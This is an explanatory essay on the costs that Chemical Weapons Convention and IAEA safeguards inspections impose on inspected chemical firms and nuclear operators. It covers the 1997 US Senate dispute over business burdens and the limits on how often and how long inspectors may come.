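# What treaty inspections cost the companies and facility operators they inspect

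## How treaty inspections reach private companies and which costs stay with them

In a treaty inspection, officials of an international body visit a site to check that a country is keeping a promise it made to other countries. Inspectors visit ordinary industrial sites under two treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks reactors, fuel plants and other places that hold nuclear material, through a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring called safeguards. Companies and facility operators do much of the work of showing that governments are keeping these promises, and they bear part of the cost. Similar inspections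 have been proposed for the data centers and chip factories behind advanced AI, and the chemical and nuclear record is the closest evidence of what they might cost the companies involved.

The CWC covers civil industry because many weapon ingredients also have peaceful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty therefore lets states make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine and research, provided they report the larger activities and accept inspections. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much civil use they have. A plant that makes none of the listed chemicals can still be inspected as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) if it synthesises organic chemicals in bulk, because its equipment could also make more dangerous ones. US rules call the products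 of such plants unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs).

The table draws on the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for inspected firms, and on BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the American rules. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that hosts chemical inspections.)

| Category | What it covers | When a site becomes open to routine inspection | Minimum notice |
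|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a weapons history and little or no civil use | It makes more than 100 grams a year in total (US rule) | 24 hours before the team enters the country |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and their ingredients with limited commercial use | One of its plants makes, processes or consumes more than 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site |
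| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and their ingredients that industry makes in large quantities | It makes more than 200 metric tons a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site |
| OCPF | Unlisted organic chemicals | It synthesises more than 200 metric tons a year in total | 120 hours before the team reaches the site |

A state can misuse a civil nuclear reactor by removing fuel without declaring it, or by putting undeclared uranium into or around the core to produce plutonium (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). For this reason, states without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA safeguards. In 2024, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's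 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### A chemical company's year

Suppose a British company's plant consumes 15 metric tons a year of a Schedule 2 chemical from the group with the 10-ton inspection threshold. Each year, staff have to check consumption for the last three calendar years and estimate it for the next one, because a single year above the threshold is enough to open the site to inspection. If the company stopped using the chemical tomorrow, the site would remain open to inspection until its last 15-ton year dropped out of the three-year window. The threshold for declaring is a tenth of the inspection threshold, as BIS explains to American firms, so a plant using 5 tons would have to file a declaration but would not be open to routine inspection for that chemical.

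The company then files its declaration with the government, which sends the required data to the OPCW. In most years no inspection follows. The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that weighs each site's risk and the time since its last inspection. The UK government says British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three to four years on average, but it declines to estimate a frequency for Schedule 3 and OCPF sites.

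An official telephones the company's contact person as soon as the OPCW's notice of an inspection arrives. A Schedule 2 site may then have two days to find the right managers, prepare a briefing and pull out the records. An American firm has four hours to consent to the inspection, and if it does not, BIS seeks an administrative warrant.

Two to four inspectors usually come, and the British government sends a host team of three to escort them, made up of two officials and a technical adviser from its defence laboratory at Porton Down. The company supplies a lockable room with power points and, if possible, an international phone line, access to a fax line and a shredder. The inspectors seal this room whenever they leave it. The company also provides lunches, because inspectors who eat on site finish sooner, and preferably a second room for the escorts.

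The first official event of an inspection is a briefing by the company. The treaty limits it to three hours, and British officials say it usually needs only one. Companies do not declare their manufacturing processes to the OPCW, so inspectors arrive knowing little about the site. A clear account of the layout, the products and the basis of the declaration can shorten the rest of the inspection.

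The company then provides guides who know the plant to lead a tour. Inspectors typically ask to see the production plant and its control room, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused buildings, and even the first-aid room and fire station. They may not operate any equipment, so site staff open valves or measure tanks for them on request.

In the records check for a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, inspectors try to build a mass balance, in which opening stock plus everything the site made or bought should equal everything it consumed, sold, lost or sent away as waste, plus what is still in stock. They need production logs, invoices, delivery notes, import papers and stocktakes, covering three years at a Schedule 2 site and the previous year at a Schedule 3 site. At an OCPF, inspectors only need to confirm the total quantity of declared chemicals for the previous year, which takes much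 less work.

Inspectors occasionally also ask for samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Site staff take them while the inspectors and escorts watch. The company then needs to provide about 20 square metres of laboratory space with power and water, where the inspectors' instruments may run overnight. The inspection team also usually grows by two people.

An inspection at such a site can last up to 96 hours, and the inspectors have a further 24 to write their preliminary findings. The company checks the draft for errors and commercially sensitive information. Small mismatches, such as an outdated address or a wrong product code, are common, and the OPCW normally asks the company to correct them in its next declaration. If there is a serious omission, the company has to correct and resubmit the declaration. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record when missing papers or blocked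 access keep them from verifying the site. Under British law, a company can be prosecuted for failing to keep adequate records or refusing sufficient access.

Besides these routine inspections, the treaty lets any member state demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, on 12 hours' notice. According to the British government, no state has yet done so.

### A nuclear operator's standing duties

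Nuclear operators also deal with inspectors, but they differ from chemical firms mainly in what they do between visits. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the non-proliferation treaty, bases safeguards on bookkeeping. Each state runs a national accounting system that divides facilities into "material balance areas", and someone has to track how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains in each area.

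The schedule of charges in the UK government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* gives a good list of the tasks that fall to the facility operator. British operators describe the facility's technical features to the regulator and report any change. They submit a yearly programme of activities, keep an approved plan for accounting and control, report each change in inventory, give notice of larger imports and exports, and explain unusual events such as an unexpected loss. The regulator can also tell them to recalibrate instruments or take extra samples.

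The operator also periodically counts all its nuclear material, and inspectors check this "physical inventory". Suppose a fuel plant starts with 100 tons of uranium, receives 50 and ships 48. Its books should show 102 tons. If the count finds 101.9, the 0.1 ton difference is "material unaccounted for", which measurement error may or may not explain. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area states the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy, so the outcome depends partly on the quality of the operator's own scales and sampling.

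Cameras, seals and detectors monitor facilities between inspections. They stay on site, where the operator has to accommodate them continuously, and in some systems they send their data out remotely. The IAEA's (2014) guide to supporting its verification work covers the storage of its equipment at facilities and the infrastructure needed to run it. A British operator needs the regulator's permission before doing anything that would significantly distort the readings. The IAEA urges designers to plan for safeguards from the first concept of a new facility, so that operators avoid expensive retrofits. Chemical companies mostly avoid this burden. The CWC provides for on-site instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but BIS does not expect any at the American ones it regulates.

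### Who pays

Three parties share the cost: the inspecting body, the government and the company.

The OPCW and the IAEA employ the inspectors and pay their salaries and travel. For chemical inspections, the host state must arrange transport, lodging, meals, interpreters and working space, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* page of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The OPCW reimburses the state for the costs its inspectors incur, but the rule gives the company no claim for staff time or lost production.

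Nuclear operators have somewhat better terms on paper. Under the IAEA's model agreement, each side bears its own expenses, but the IAEA pays for additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request, and for "extraordinary expenses" that follow from a specific request if it agreed to do so beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeats this undertaking for American operators in its rule *§ 75.46 Expenses* and tells them which extraordinary items the IAEA has accepted. Operators still bear the cost of ordinary cooperation, however many hours it takes.

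Governments generally pay for the host team. In the United States, a firm can ask BIS for a free advance team to help it prepare. Every OPCW team enters India through Delhi, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention considers it the state's job to get the inspectors from there to the plant.

Since 1 April 2022, British nuclear operators have paid fees to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator, for safeguards work that was previously free. The fees cover the ONR officer who accompanies an IAEA inspector, ONR's own inspections, its time reading operators' reports, and overheads such as training, offices and IT. ONR may not charge more than its reasonable costs, and facilities with limited operation pay nothing. After complaints from industry, the government also agreed to fund some activities itself (ONR, *Government response*, 2021). The fees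 may still change, since the government opened a consultation on amending them in August 2025 (*Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations*, 2025). A comparison of British and American nuclear operators' costs has to account for these fees, because British operators may pay for work that the government would fund elsewhere.

The company bears the remaining costs, which include staff time, legal work, lost output and the services it provides on site. An inspected American chemical firm must report its total inspection-related costs to BIS within 90 days. BIS suggests listing the costs of personnel (production-line, administrative and legal), producing records, and any shutdown of chemical production or processing. These categories fit the costs of a visit, but they leave out the declaration work a firm does every year whether or not inspectors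 come, and any loss from a leaked trade secret.

### Five kinds of company cost

A fuller sorting of the company's share has five kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | At a chemical plant | At a nuclear facility |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Checking thresholds, keeping records, filing reports | Running the material accounts, taking the physical inventory, reporting changes |
| Hosting | Preparing for the visit, briefing and guiding inspectors, finding papers, legal advice, rooms and meals | Accompanying inspectors, taking samples for them, answering questions about the accounts |
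| Downtime | Production that stops or slows because of the visit | Output lost while staff count material or inspectors measure it |
| Installed equipment | Rare | Space, power and data links for cameras, seals and detectors, and any retrofit to fit them |
| Exposure of secrets | Harm if process or customer details leak, and the precautions against it | The same, for fuel designs and plant technology |

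Some items could go in two rows, so they are assigned as follows. The records check uses the paperwork behind the declaration, but it counts as hosting because staff do it only when inspectors are there. The physical inventory counts as a declaration cost, while any production the operator gives up during the count is downtime. British nuclear fees are classified by the work they cover, so the escort's time is hosting and ONR's review of the accounts is a declaration cost.

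Both treaties do more to prevent downtime than any other cost. CWC inspectors must avoid unnecessarily hampering or delaying a plant's operation, and under the IAEA's model agreement, states and the agency must avoid "undue interference" in the running of facilities. Neither rule guarantees that a plant will lose no output, and BIS asks about shutdowns, which suggests it thinks they can happen.

The cost of exposing secrets is harder to estimate than the other costs. Part of it is the labour of preventing exposure, such as covering equipment, logging off computers and agreeing on a route that avoids a sensitive area. Treaty practitioners call such arrangements managed access. The rest is the loss from a leak, which may never happen and which a company may not notice if it does.

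## The dispute over whether chemical inspections would burden business

American companies argued about these costs before any of them had hosted an OPCW inspector. The United States could join the CWC only if two-thirds of the Senate agreed, and the treaty was going to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. Two weeks before that date, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned witnesses about how the treaty would affect business. The chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed ratification, and the senior Democrat, Joseph Biden, supported it. The hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), contains most of the estimates that either side could offer, all of which were forecasts.

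### How the industry came to support the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) was the main business group supporting ratification. Its roughly 190 member companies held more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals and owned most of the plants that the treaty would open to routine inspection.

The chemical industry had once opposed a chemical weapons treaty. After the First World War, firms that had made chemical weapons lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement that banned the use of such weapons in war. They succeeded, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, traces the industry's change of position to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers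 that military work could seriously damage their image.

The CMA began supporting talks on a global ban in 1978, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They would rather shape a treaty than live with one that others had written. Supporting a ban would also be good publicity, while opposing one would look terrible.

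Some scholars explain the chemical industry's support for a ban mainly by its concern for its public image. They argue that an industry will accept rules that look costly if supporting them repairs a damaged reputation and so protects its long-run profits. Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s had hurt chemical companies' reputations enough to make repairing them worth the expense. This argument explains fairly well why the CMA backed a ban at all, but less well why it then spent years on the details of inspection procedure, which the public was never going to notice. A wish to control the terms seems to explain that better.

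In October 1987 the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and senior executives from ten large companies began meeting regularly with American officials. A 1989 conference in Canberra brought diplomats together with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. It led to an industry forum in Geneva, where governments were negotiating the text. Industry experts there helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants, including limits on intrusiveness and protections for trade secrets.

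In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to open more plants to inspection. The draft covered plants that made chemicals with both civil and military uses, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each plant would then have a low chance of a visit, and foreign competitors would bear more of the burden. The negotiators widened the coverage considerably, though by less than industry had asked. The American government first liked the idea but then drew back because the wider rule would have exposed sensitive military sites.

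For a large company with plants in the original categories, this was a sensible trade-off. But wider coverage also affected more small firms that had no part in the Geneva negotiations, and the treaty's critics later claimed to represent those firms.

### What the trial inspections tested

The CMA also ran seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities to test whether the protections against unreasonable searches and industrial espionage would work, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997). The working group, which was campaigning for ratification, reported that they did. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, told senators that the association had also tested the declaration forms at its members' plants and found the requirements "reasonable and manageable".

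These trials are better evidence about secrets than about costs. Neither Webber nor the working group said what any of the seven had cost the host plant. The CMA's board wrote to the Senate that it had tested the treaty's record-keeping and inspection provisions and that the benefits far outweighed the costs, but it gave no cost figure.

Government scientists had run their own exercises, with less comforting results. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms-control official working at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described them to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Chemists took samples at two industrial plants and analysed them with a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its compounds. At one plant they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they could identify the product and some details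 of how the company made it from soil and water collected outside the buildings.

The treaty addressed part of this problem by restricting the compounds that inspectors' instruments could search for and by keeping samples on site unless analysis there left a question open. Bailey objected that residue stayed in the instrument even after thorough cleaning, so a cautious company would have to buy and keep the parts that had touched its samples. She estimated that this would cost about $15,000 per inspection. A dishonest inspector could also collect air in a vial disguised as a pen.

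William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee inspections of civil plants, answered that the Defense Department had worked out procedures for escorts to control what the instruments revealed. He and Bailey did not settle the point. The Livermore exercises measured how much a skilled chemist could learn from a sample, while the CMA tested whether a plant could protect itself from inspectors who followed the rules. Both results could be right, in which case the risk depended on how many inspectors would cheat.

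### The price of staying out

Supporters also argued that American companies would pay more if the Senate rejected the treaty, because the CWC restricts trade with nonmembers. For the first three years, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to nonmembers only with a certificate that the buyer would use them peacefully. After that, they could not sell them to nonmembers at all. The United States had insisted on these penalties to pressure states that might refuse to join.

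In September 1996 the CMA said the ban could affect about $600 million a year of American exports. In March 1997 it put the upper limit for exports at $227 million. Helms asked Webber whether the association just picked whatever number would excite people. Webber conceded that the original claim needed correcting and said that $500 million to $600 million was the total for exports and imports combined.

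The Republican Policy Committee, which briefs Republican senators, used the lower figure, $227 million, which its *Important Questions Remain* (1997) puts at about 0.38 percent of American chemical exports. Critics also argued in the same paper that if imports worth up to $426 million stopped, American firms could make the same chemicals and might gain overall. Helms added that more than half of the threatened exports were of one pesticide, Amiton, which mostly went to countries that had not ratified the treaty either. Webber did not have the sales data with him and promised an analysis, but it was not available when the committee printed its record.

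Webber worried more about trade barriers, whose cost was harder to estimate. Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April, and he feared that other countries would put up barriers to much of the industry's $60 billion in yearly exports. Helms doubted that Europeans would restrict trade with their own subsidiaries, since just under 30 percent of the CMA's member companies were foreign-owned.

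The CMA also oversimplified when it compared lost exports with inspection costs. A company that loses a $1 million order loses only the profit, because it avoids the expense of making the goods, while a company that spends $1 million on compliance loses the whole amount. The two losses would also fall on different companies. Exporters of Schedule 2 chemicals had a lot to gain from ratification, but a small producer with no exports would get the paperwork and no benefit. The CMA's argument may therefore have held for its exporting members but not for other companies.

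### The case for the firms outside the associations

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, had opposed the treaty for years. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an early paper for the foundation, Rebarber (1994) objected that inspectors could enter plants that nobody suspected of wrongdoing, possibly including farm businesses that used certain fertilizers or pesticides. He expected heavy extra costs for chemical companies but did not estimate them.

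Two years later, in Heritage's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Spring (1996) counted more than 7,700 American facilities that might have to report or accept inspections. He put the direct cost to business at up to $200 million a year and the indirect cost in the billions. He also suggested that the CMA might want the treaty because it hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told senators that charges of this kind were shameful and that the industry had long supported strict export controls.

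If 7,700 facilities shared $200 million, each would pay about $26,000 a year. Inspections could account for only a small part of the total. Reinsch expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year, which would cost $20 million even at $500,000 each, the highest figure any witness gave. The rest would have to come from declarations. Helms, however, cited two small producers of unlisted organic chemicals that expected to spend only $1,500 to $2,000 on their reports. People also gave the $200 million figure different meanings as they repeated it. At the hearing, the magazine publisher Steve Forbes described it as the yearly cost to taxpayers of a new international bureaucracy, and another witness applied it to companies and taxpayers together.

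The critics had a better argument when they said the treaty would burden small firms more than large ones. Forbes took this argument from Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a drug company. Large firms already have lawyers and compliance staff, so a new rule costs them little extra and may even protect them by hurting smaller competitors. If that is right, the CMA's support is weak evidence that the treaty would be cheap for other companies. Webber replied that a third of his members had sales below $100 million. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 260 members were typically small businesses, also supported the treaty. So did the main associations for biotechnology and prescription drugs, although drug makers later opposed inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

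Kevin Kearns spoke for the US Business and Industrial Council, which had more than 1,000 member companies, mostly family-owned or closely held. Treaty supporters often cited the National Federation of Independent Business, the country's best-known small-business lobby, which expected the treaty to have no effect on its members. Kearns replied that those members ran luncheonettes and insurance agencies, so the federation's view meant little for a manufacturer with 300 employees.

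He also objected to how officials estimated the time for declarations. The Commerce Department expected the forms to take between 2.5 and 9 hours per chemical. Kearns accepted that a company could fill in the simplest form in 2.5 hours. But he argued that its staff would first have to find out whether any covered chemical entered their process, perhaps in something bought from a supplier. That search could take hundreds of hours, and an owner facing a fine of up to $50,000 would not skip it. Kearns estimated that an inspection would cost a company $10,000 to $500,000. He gave the committee no source for this range, which is so wide that it is hard to use.

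Wayne Spears, a factory owner who made plastic pipe fittings, did not know whether the treaty applied to him. He employed 1,100 people and used acetone and some resins. He had planned to add half a million square feet of factory space and 200 to 300 jobs, but said he would not go ahead while the treaty's effects were unclear. He guarded his methods so closely that he did not let even his machine suppliers into his plants.

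Biden answered that Spears was "not even in the game", because the treaty did not cover companies that merely used such chemicals. Biden seems to have been right about declarations and routine inspections. But a challenge inspection can take place anywhere, so the surprise visit Spears feared was unlikely but possible. His testimony also shows that a company can delay an investment over a rule that will never apply to it, a cost that no compliance estimate included.

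#### Warrants, fines and compensation

Forbes argued that the treaty would violate the Fourth Amendment by allowing searches without a warrant or probable cause. He also quoted the former judge Robert Bork, who thought that taking data and samples might amount to seizing private property without compensation. Bailey acknowledged that a company could refuse a challenge inspection and make the government seek a warrant, but she expected most to consent for fear of bad publicity.

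Biden replied that federal inspectors already enter workplaces under dozens of laws. The Supreme Court had held in 1978 that a judge could grant a warrant for a workplace-safety inspection without evidence of a particular violation, if the inspection followed reasonable standards. Biden offered to go further for challenge inspections and require a criminal warrant based on probable cause. This answered the constitutional objection reasonably well, but it did not cover companies' legal fees.

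Compensation was an open question for supporters too. The Office of Technology Assessment had reported that the industry wanted a simple way to claim for damage caused by inspectors, and that the government would be liable only if it agreed to be. Sterling Chemicals, a Texas producer, raised another legal risk in a letter to the committee. It feared that officials from American environmental and workplace-safety agencies would accompany the inspectors and use the visit to find violations of their agencies' rules.

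#### A small company with something to hide

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical made the most careful case for concern. His company had 200 employees and made specialty organic chemicals in Texas, none of them on the treaty's schedules. He supported the treaty's aim and said the declaration would take some extra time but not be unduly burdensome. He worried that filing it would open the plant to inspection.

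Johnson said this mattered more to him than to a big commodity producer. Companies make commodity chemicals such as ethylene in large, continuous plants, using technology that is for sale or published. Specialty producers make small batches of many products in the same equipment, using methods they developed themselves and do not license. An inspector watching one of Dixie's reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time, which the company could not make secret again once they got out.

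Biden called this a legitimate worry. Reinsch said that his department would meet with the company beforehand and draft an agreement on what inspectors could not see, although the treaty made such agreements optional for plants like Dixie's. Biden had asked whether a plant could shut down a process while inspectors were there, and Reinsch did not rule it out. A company that shut down a process to keep it secret would lose production.

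Bruce Merrifield, a former Commerce Department official who by then ran a technology company, told the committee that industrial espionage already cost the country $25 billion to $100 billion a year. He feared that inspections would greatly increase it. His figure covered existing theft, so it can't be used to estimate how much inspectors would add.

### The Defense Department's figures

The RPC reported that critics pointed to Defense Department figures as evidence that inspections would be expensive. Bailey gave the committee a figure of $200,000 to $500,000 per site for preparing the department's own facilities, where staff would have to protect military secrets. She cited similar costs at nuclear weapons sites, including about $400,000 to prepare the Savannah River plant for a Russian visit. These figures are poor guides to what a solvent maker would spend. Bailey herself used them to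 argue that the government should budget for preparing its own sites.

Supporters answered that no reliable estimate for companies existed. They thought the best comparison was what a firm spends on average on an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This was a fairer comparison because those inspectors also visit ordinary factories and read their records, but it still did not make the cost trivial. Johnson used EPA inspections to estimate a cost of up to about $50,000 per site, which he described as neither a perfect number nor a total guess.

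The estimates that reached senators measured quite different things.

| Who gave the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns, US Business and Industrial Council | One inspection of one company | $10,000 to $500,000 |
| Johnson, Dixie Chemical | One inspection, judging by EPA visits | Up to about $50,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals | Preparing to manage and complete an inspection, without duplicate samples | At least $200,000 to $300,000 |
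| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner | A year's compliance at three refineries | Up to $500,000 |
| Companies cited by Helms | Filing declarations | $1,500 to $2,000 at two small producers, up to $250,000 at a large diversified firm |
| Bailey, citing the Defense Department | Preparing one defense site | $200,000 to $500,000 |
| Spring | Direct cost to all American business, per year | Up to $200 million |

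Ultramar's $500,000 estimate needs particular caution. The company listed seven chemicals that it thought its refineries would have to report, including chlorine, hydrogen, ammonia and sulfuric acid. None is on the treaty's schedules, and none is an organic chemical. Ultramar admitted that it did not understand the treaty thoroughly, and its estimate was probably for a duty it did not have.

Sterling's president wrote to Helms about the treaty's costs, while another senior Sterling executive, a member of the CMA's board, signed the board's letter endorsing the treaty. These positions are compatible, since a company can support a treaty it considers expensive. Sterling told the committee that it strongly supported a worldwide ban.

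### The 1993 forecast

The Office of Technology Assessment had studied these questions four years before the hearing, and both sides used its work. It worked for Congress and took no side in the dispute, so its findings are the closest to a neutral forecast from the time. Ultramar attributed to it an estimate of $10,000 to $50,000 per inspection, which the company considered extremely optimistic for a refinery.

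The office expected paperwork to increase only marginally for large firms and to be a proportionately heavier load for small ones. Chemical companies were already used to reporting. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, some 1,700 people spent most of their time supplying environmental and statistical data to federal and state regulators. But the treaty covered some chemicals that environmental rules did not, and it set some lower thresholds and shorter deadlines. A company could not simply copy its old reports, and might need new accounting routines to produce the figures in time.

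Small batch producers were in the worst position because they had few staff and changed their processes often. The United States had roughly 230 custom chemical companies, most with fewer than 100 employees. Many small firms also did not know that the treaty covered them. In early 1993 the government's arms-control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and only 110 took part.

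The office found that the threat to companies' secrets was real but manageable. The harm would depend on how often inspectors came, what they already knew, whether they intended to steal, and whether anyone would pay for the information. Spies had many other methods, so inspections might increase the danger only slightly. Companies could cover equipment and negotiate the terms of access, and the government could help by testing these precautions in mock inspections.

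Overall, the office concluded that American industry would need extensive preparation to keep the burden down. This gave some support to both sides, because it meant that a well-prepared company could expect a tolerable inspection, but also that preparation was itself a cost, which would weigh more on firms that had never heard of the treaty.

The office also expected chemical producers to avoid publicly opposing ratification, because the ban was popular, and instead try to protect their interests in the law implementing the treaty. Industry endorsements in 1997 are therefore limited evidence about cost. Silence from smaller firms is no better evidence, since many had not yet noticed the treaty.

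### The facts on which the sides disagreed

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, which left the factual disputes where they were.

Forecasts of what one inspection would cost a commercial plant ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, partly because people counted different things. An estimate for the visit alone leaves out the weeks of preparation that Sterling had in mind, and a first inspection may cost more than a second. Only records of what inspected firms spent could narrow the range.

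Part of the dispute was over whether companies would lose secrets. In 1989 Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber later told Helms that the negotiators had since fixed the problem and that Carpenter now agreed. Bailey thought that theft would be nearly impossible to detect. If she was right, a lack of reported thefts after ratification would not show that inspectors took nothing.

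The government's estimate of how many facilities the treaty would affect fell from more than 11,200 in 1993 to 6,300 in 1994, 3,000 in 1996 and 2,000 by the time of the hearing. Officials said that many plants had turned out to fall below the thresholds, and that exemptions would remove whole industries, including brewers and plastics makers. Helms suspected that they were lowering the number to calm the Senate. He said that the government's own database had no confirmation either way for 5,583 facilities, and that only 668 had acknowledged that they would have duties under the treaty.

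The two sides also meant different things by "affected". The critics' figure of 8,000 companies included every company that might have to file a form, while supporters focused on the much smaller number likely to be inspected. In *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention put that number at about 140 and said some 1,800 others would only have to tick a box showing how much they produced.

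Johnson's company was among those 1,800, and he noticed that its low risk of inspection depended on a limit that might change. The treaty allowed at most 20 routine inspections a year in any one country for Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals combined. Johnson asked whether the limit could be raised later. Biden first thought any increase would need the Senate's approval, then admitted he was not sure, because the limit was in an annex. In May he wrote to Johnson that member states could in theory raise it, but that the government's arms-control agency considered this highly unlikely.

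## Industry's demand for limits on how often and how long inspectors come

Johnson's question about the limit of 20 inspections reflects a third position, which got little attention at the hearing. A company can agree to inspections and still want the treaty to limit their number and length. It can then work out in advance the most that inspections could cost it in a year, which it can't do if an inspecting body decides these things later. Governments had argued for such limits on behalf of nuclear operators almost thirty years earlier.

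### The ceiling on nuclear inspections

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, governments still had to negotiate how inspections under it would work. West Germany and Japan were building large civil nuclear industries and hoped to export reactors and fuel. Their main competitors were in countries with nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not require to accept inspections. German and Japanese firms feared that inspectors would slow their plants and learn their designs while American plants ran undisturbed.

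The United States and Britain had tried to answer this in December 1967 by offering to open their civil plants to the IAEA as well. The treaty also requires safeguards to avoid hampering countries' economic or technological development. This general promise did not satisfy West Germany or Japan. When Japan signed the treaty in February 1970, it declared that its safeguards agreement must not leave it worse off than other countries. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, nor Japan until 1976.

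The IAEA's older rules gave industry a reason to worry. They measured nuclear material in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms of uranium at 4 percent count as 0.16 effective kilograms. The older rules allowed up to 12 routine inspections a year at plants with no more than 60 effective kilograms, and access at all times at plants with more. A large power reactor would have been open to inspectors at all times.

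A committee open to all IAEA members wrote the new model agreement in Vienna between June 1970 and early 1971. Researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear center in West Germany had argued that inspectors could account for nuclear material with less intrusion by measuring it at a few points it had to pass through, using instruments where possible, instead of going everywhere in a plant. The committee adopted this idea for routine inspections, which normally give inspectors access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records.

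The committee also set a ceiling on inspection effort in paragraph 80 of the agreement, often called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Effort is measured in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day. In the formulas for the ceiling, E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms.

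| Facility with more than 5 effective kilograms | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is greater |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

Smaller facilities get at most one routine inspection a year.

The fuel plant in the earlier example held about 100 tons of uranium. If that uranium is enriched to 4 percent, the inventory is 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 160 effective kilograms, and the ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 160, or 164 person-days a year. A plant that handles 2.5 tons of plutonium a year, or 2,500 effective kilograms, has a ceiling of 30 × √2,500, or 1,500 person-days, which is enough for four inspectors to be there every day of the year.

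These ceilings protect individual operators less than they seem to. The agreement adds up the allowances for all the facilities of one type in a country, so the IAEA could in principle spend more than 50 days at one reactor and fewer at another. A government that thinks inspectors are concentrating too much on particular facilities can only ask for consultations. The ceilings also exclude special inspections, which the IAEA can request when routine ones do not give it enough information.

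A person-day measures the inspectors' effort rather than the operator's. Ten one-day visits by one inspector use as much of the allowance as a single one-day visit by ten inspectors, but the operator has to prepare, escort and answer questions ten times instead of once. West Germany and Japan therefore got a limit on inspection effort, which is related to an operator's costs but doesn't cap them directly.

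#### Fewer visits to power reactors

Visits to ordinary power reactors have usually taken much less time than the limit allows. Most of these are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Their fuel sits in a closed vessel that operators open only to refuel, typically every year or two, so inspectors have little to count in between.

In the 1990s the IAEA nevertheless visited about four times a year so that it could detect the removal of spent fuel within three months. Inspectors checked the physical inventory on one visit, and on the other three they checked that nothing had changed since the last visit. If two inspectors spent two days on each visit, they would use 16 of the 50 person-days.

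The IAEA later cut these visits under a system called integrated safeguards, which depends on the Additional Protocol, an agreement introduced in 1997 under which countries give the agency more information and wider access. If the agency concludes from this that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, it can relax some routine checks. For spent fuel at light-water reactors, it now aims to detect a removal within a year instead of three months.

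A light-water reactor then gets one scheduled inspection a year instead of four. The IAEA also visits randomly chosen reactors at short notice. If a company has ten reactors and the agency picks one in five, the company would host 10 scheduled visits and 2 random ones a year, compared with 40 before. Japan's power reactors began moving to this system in 2004.

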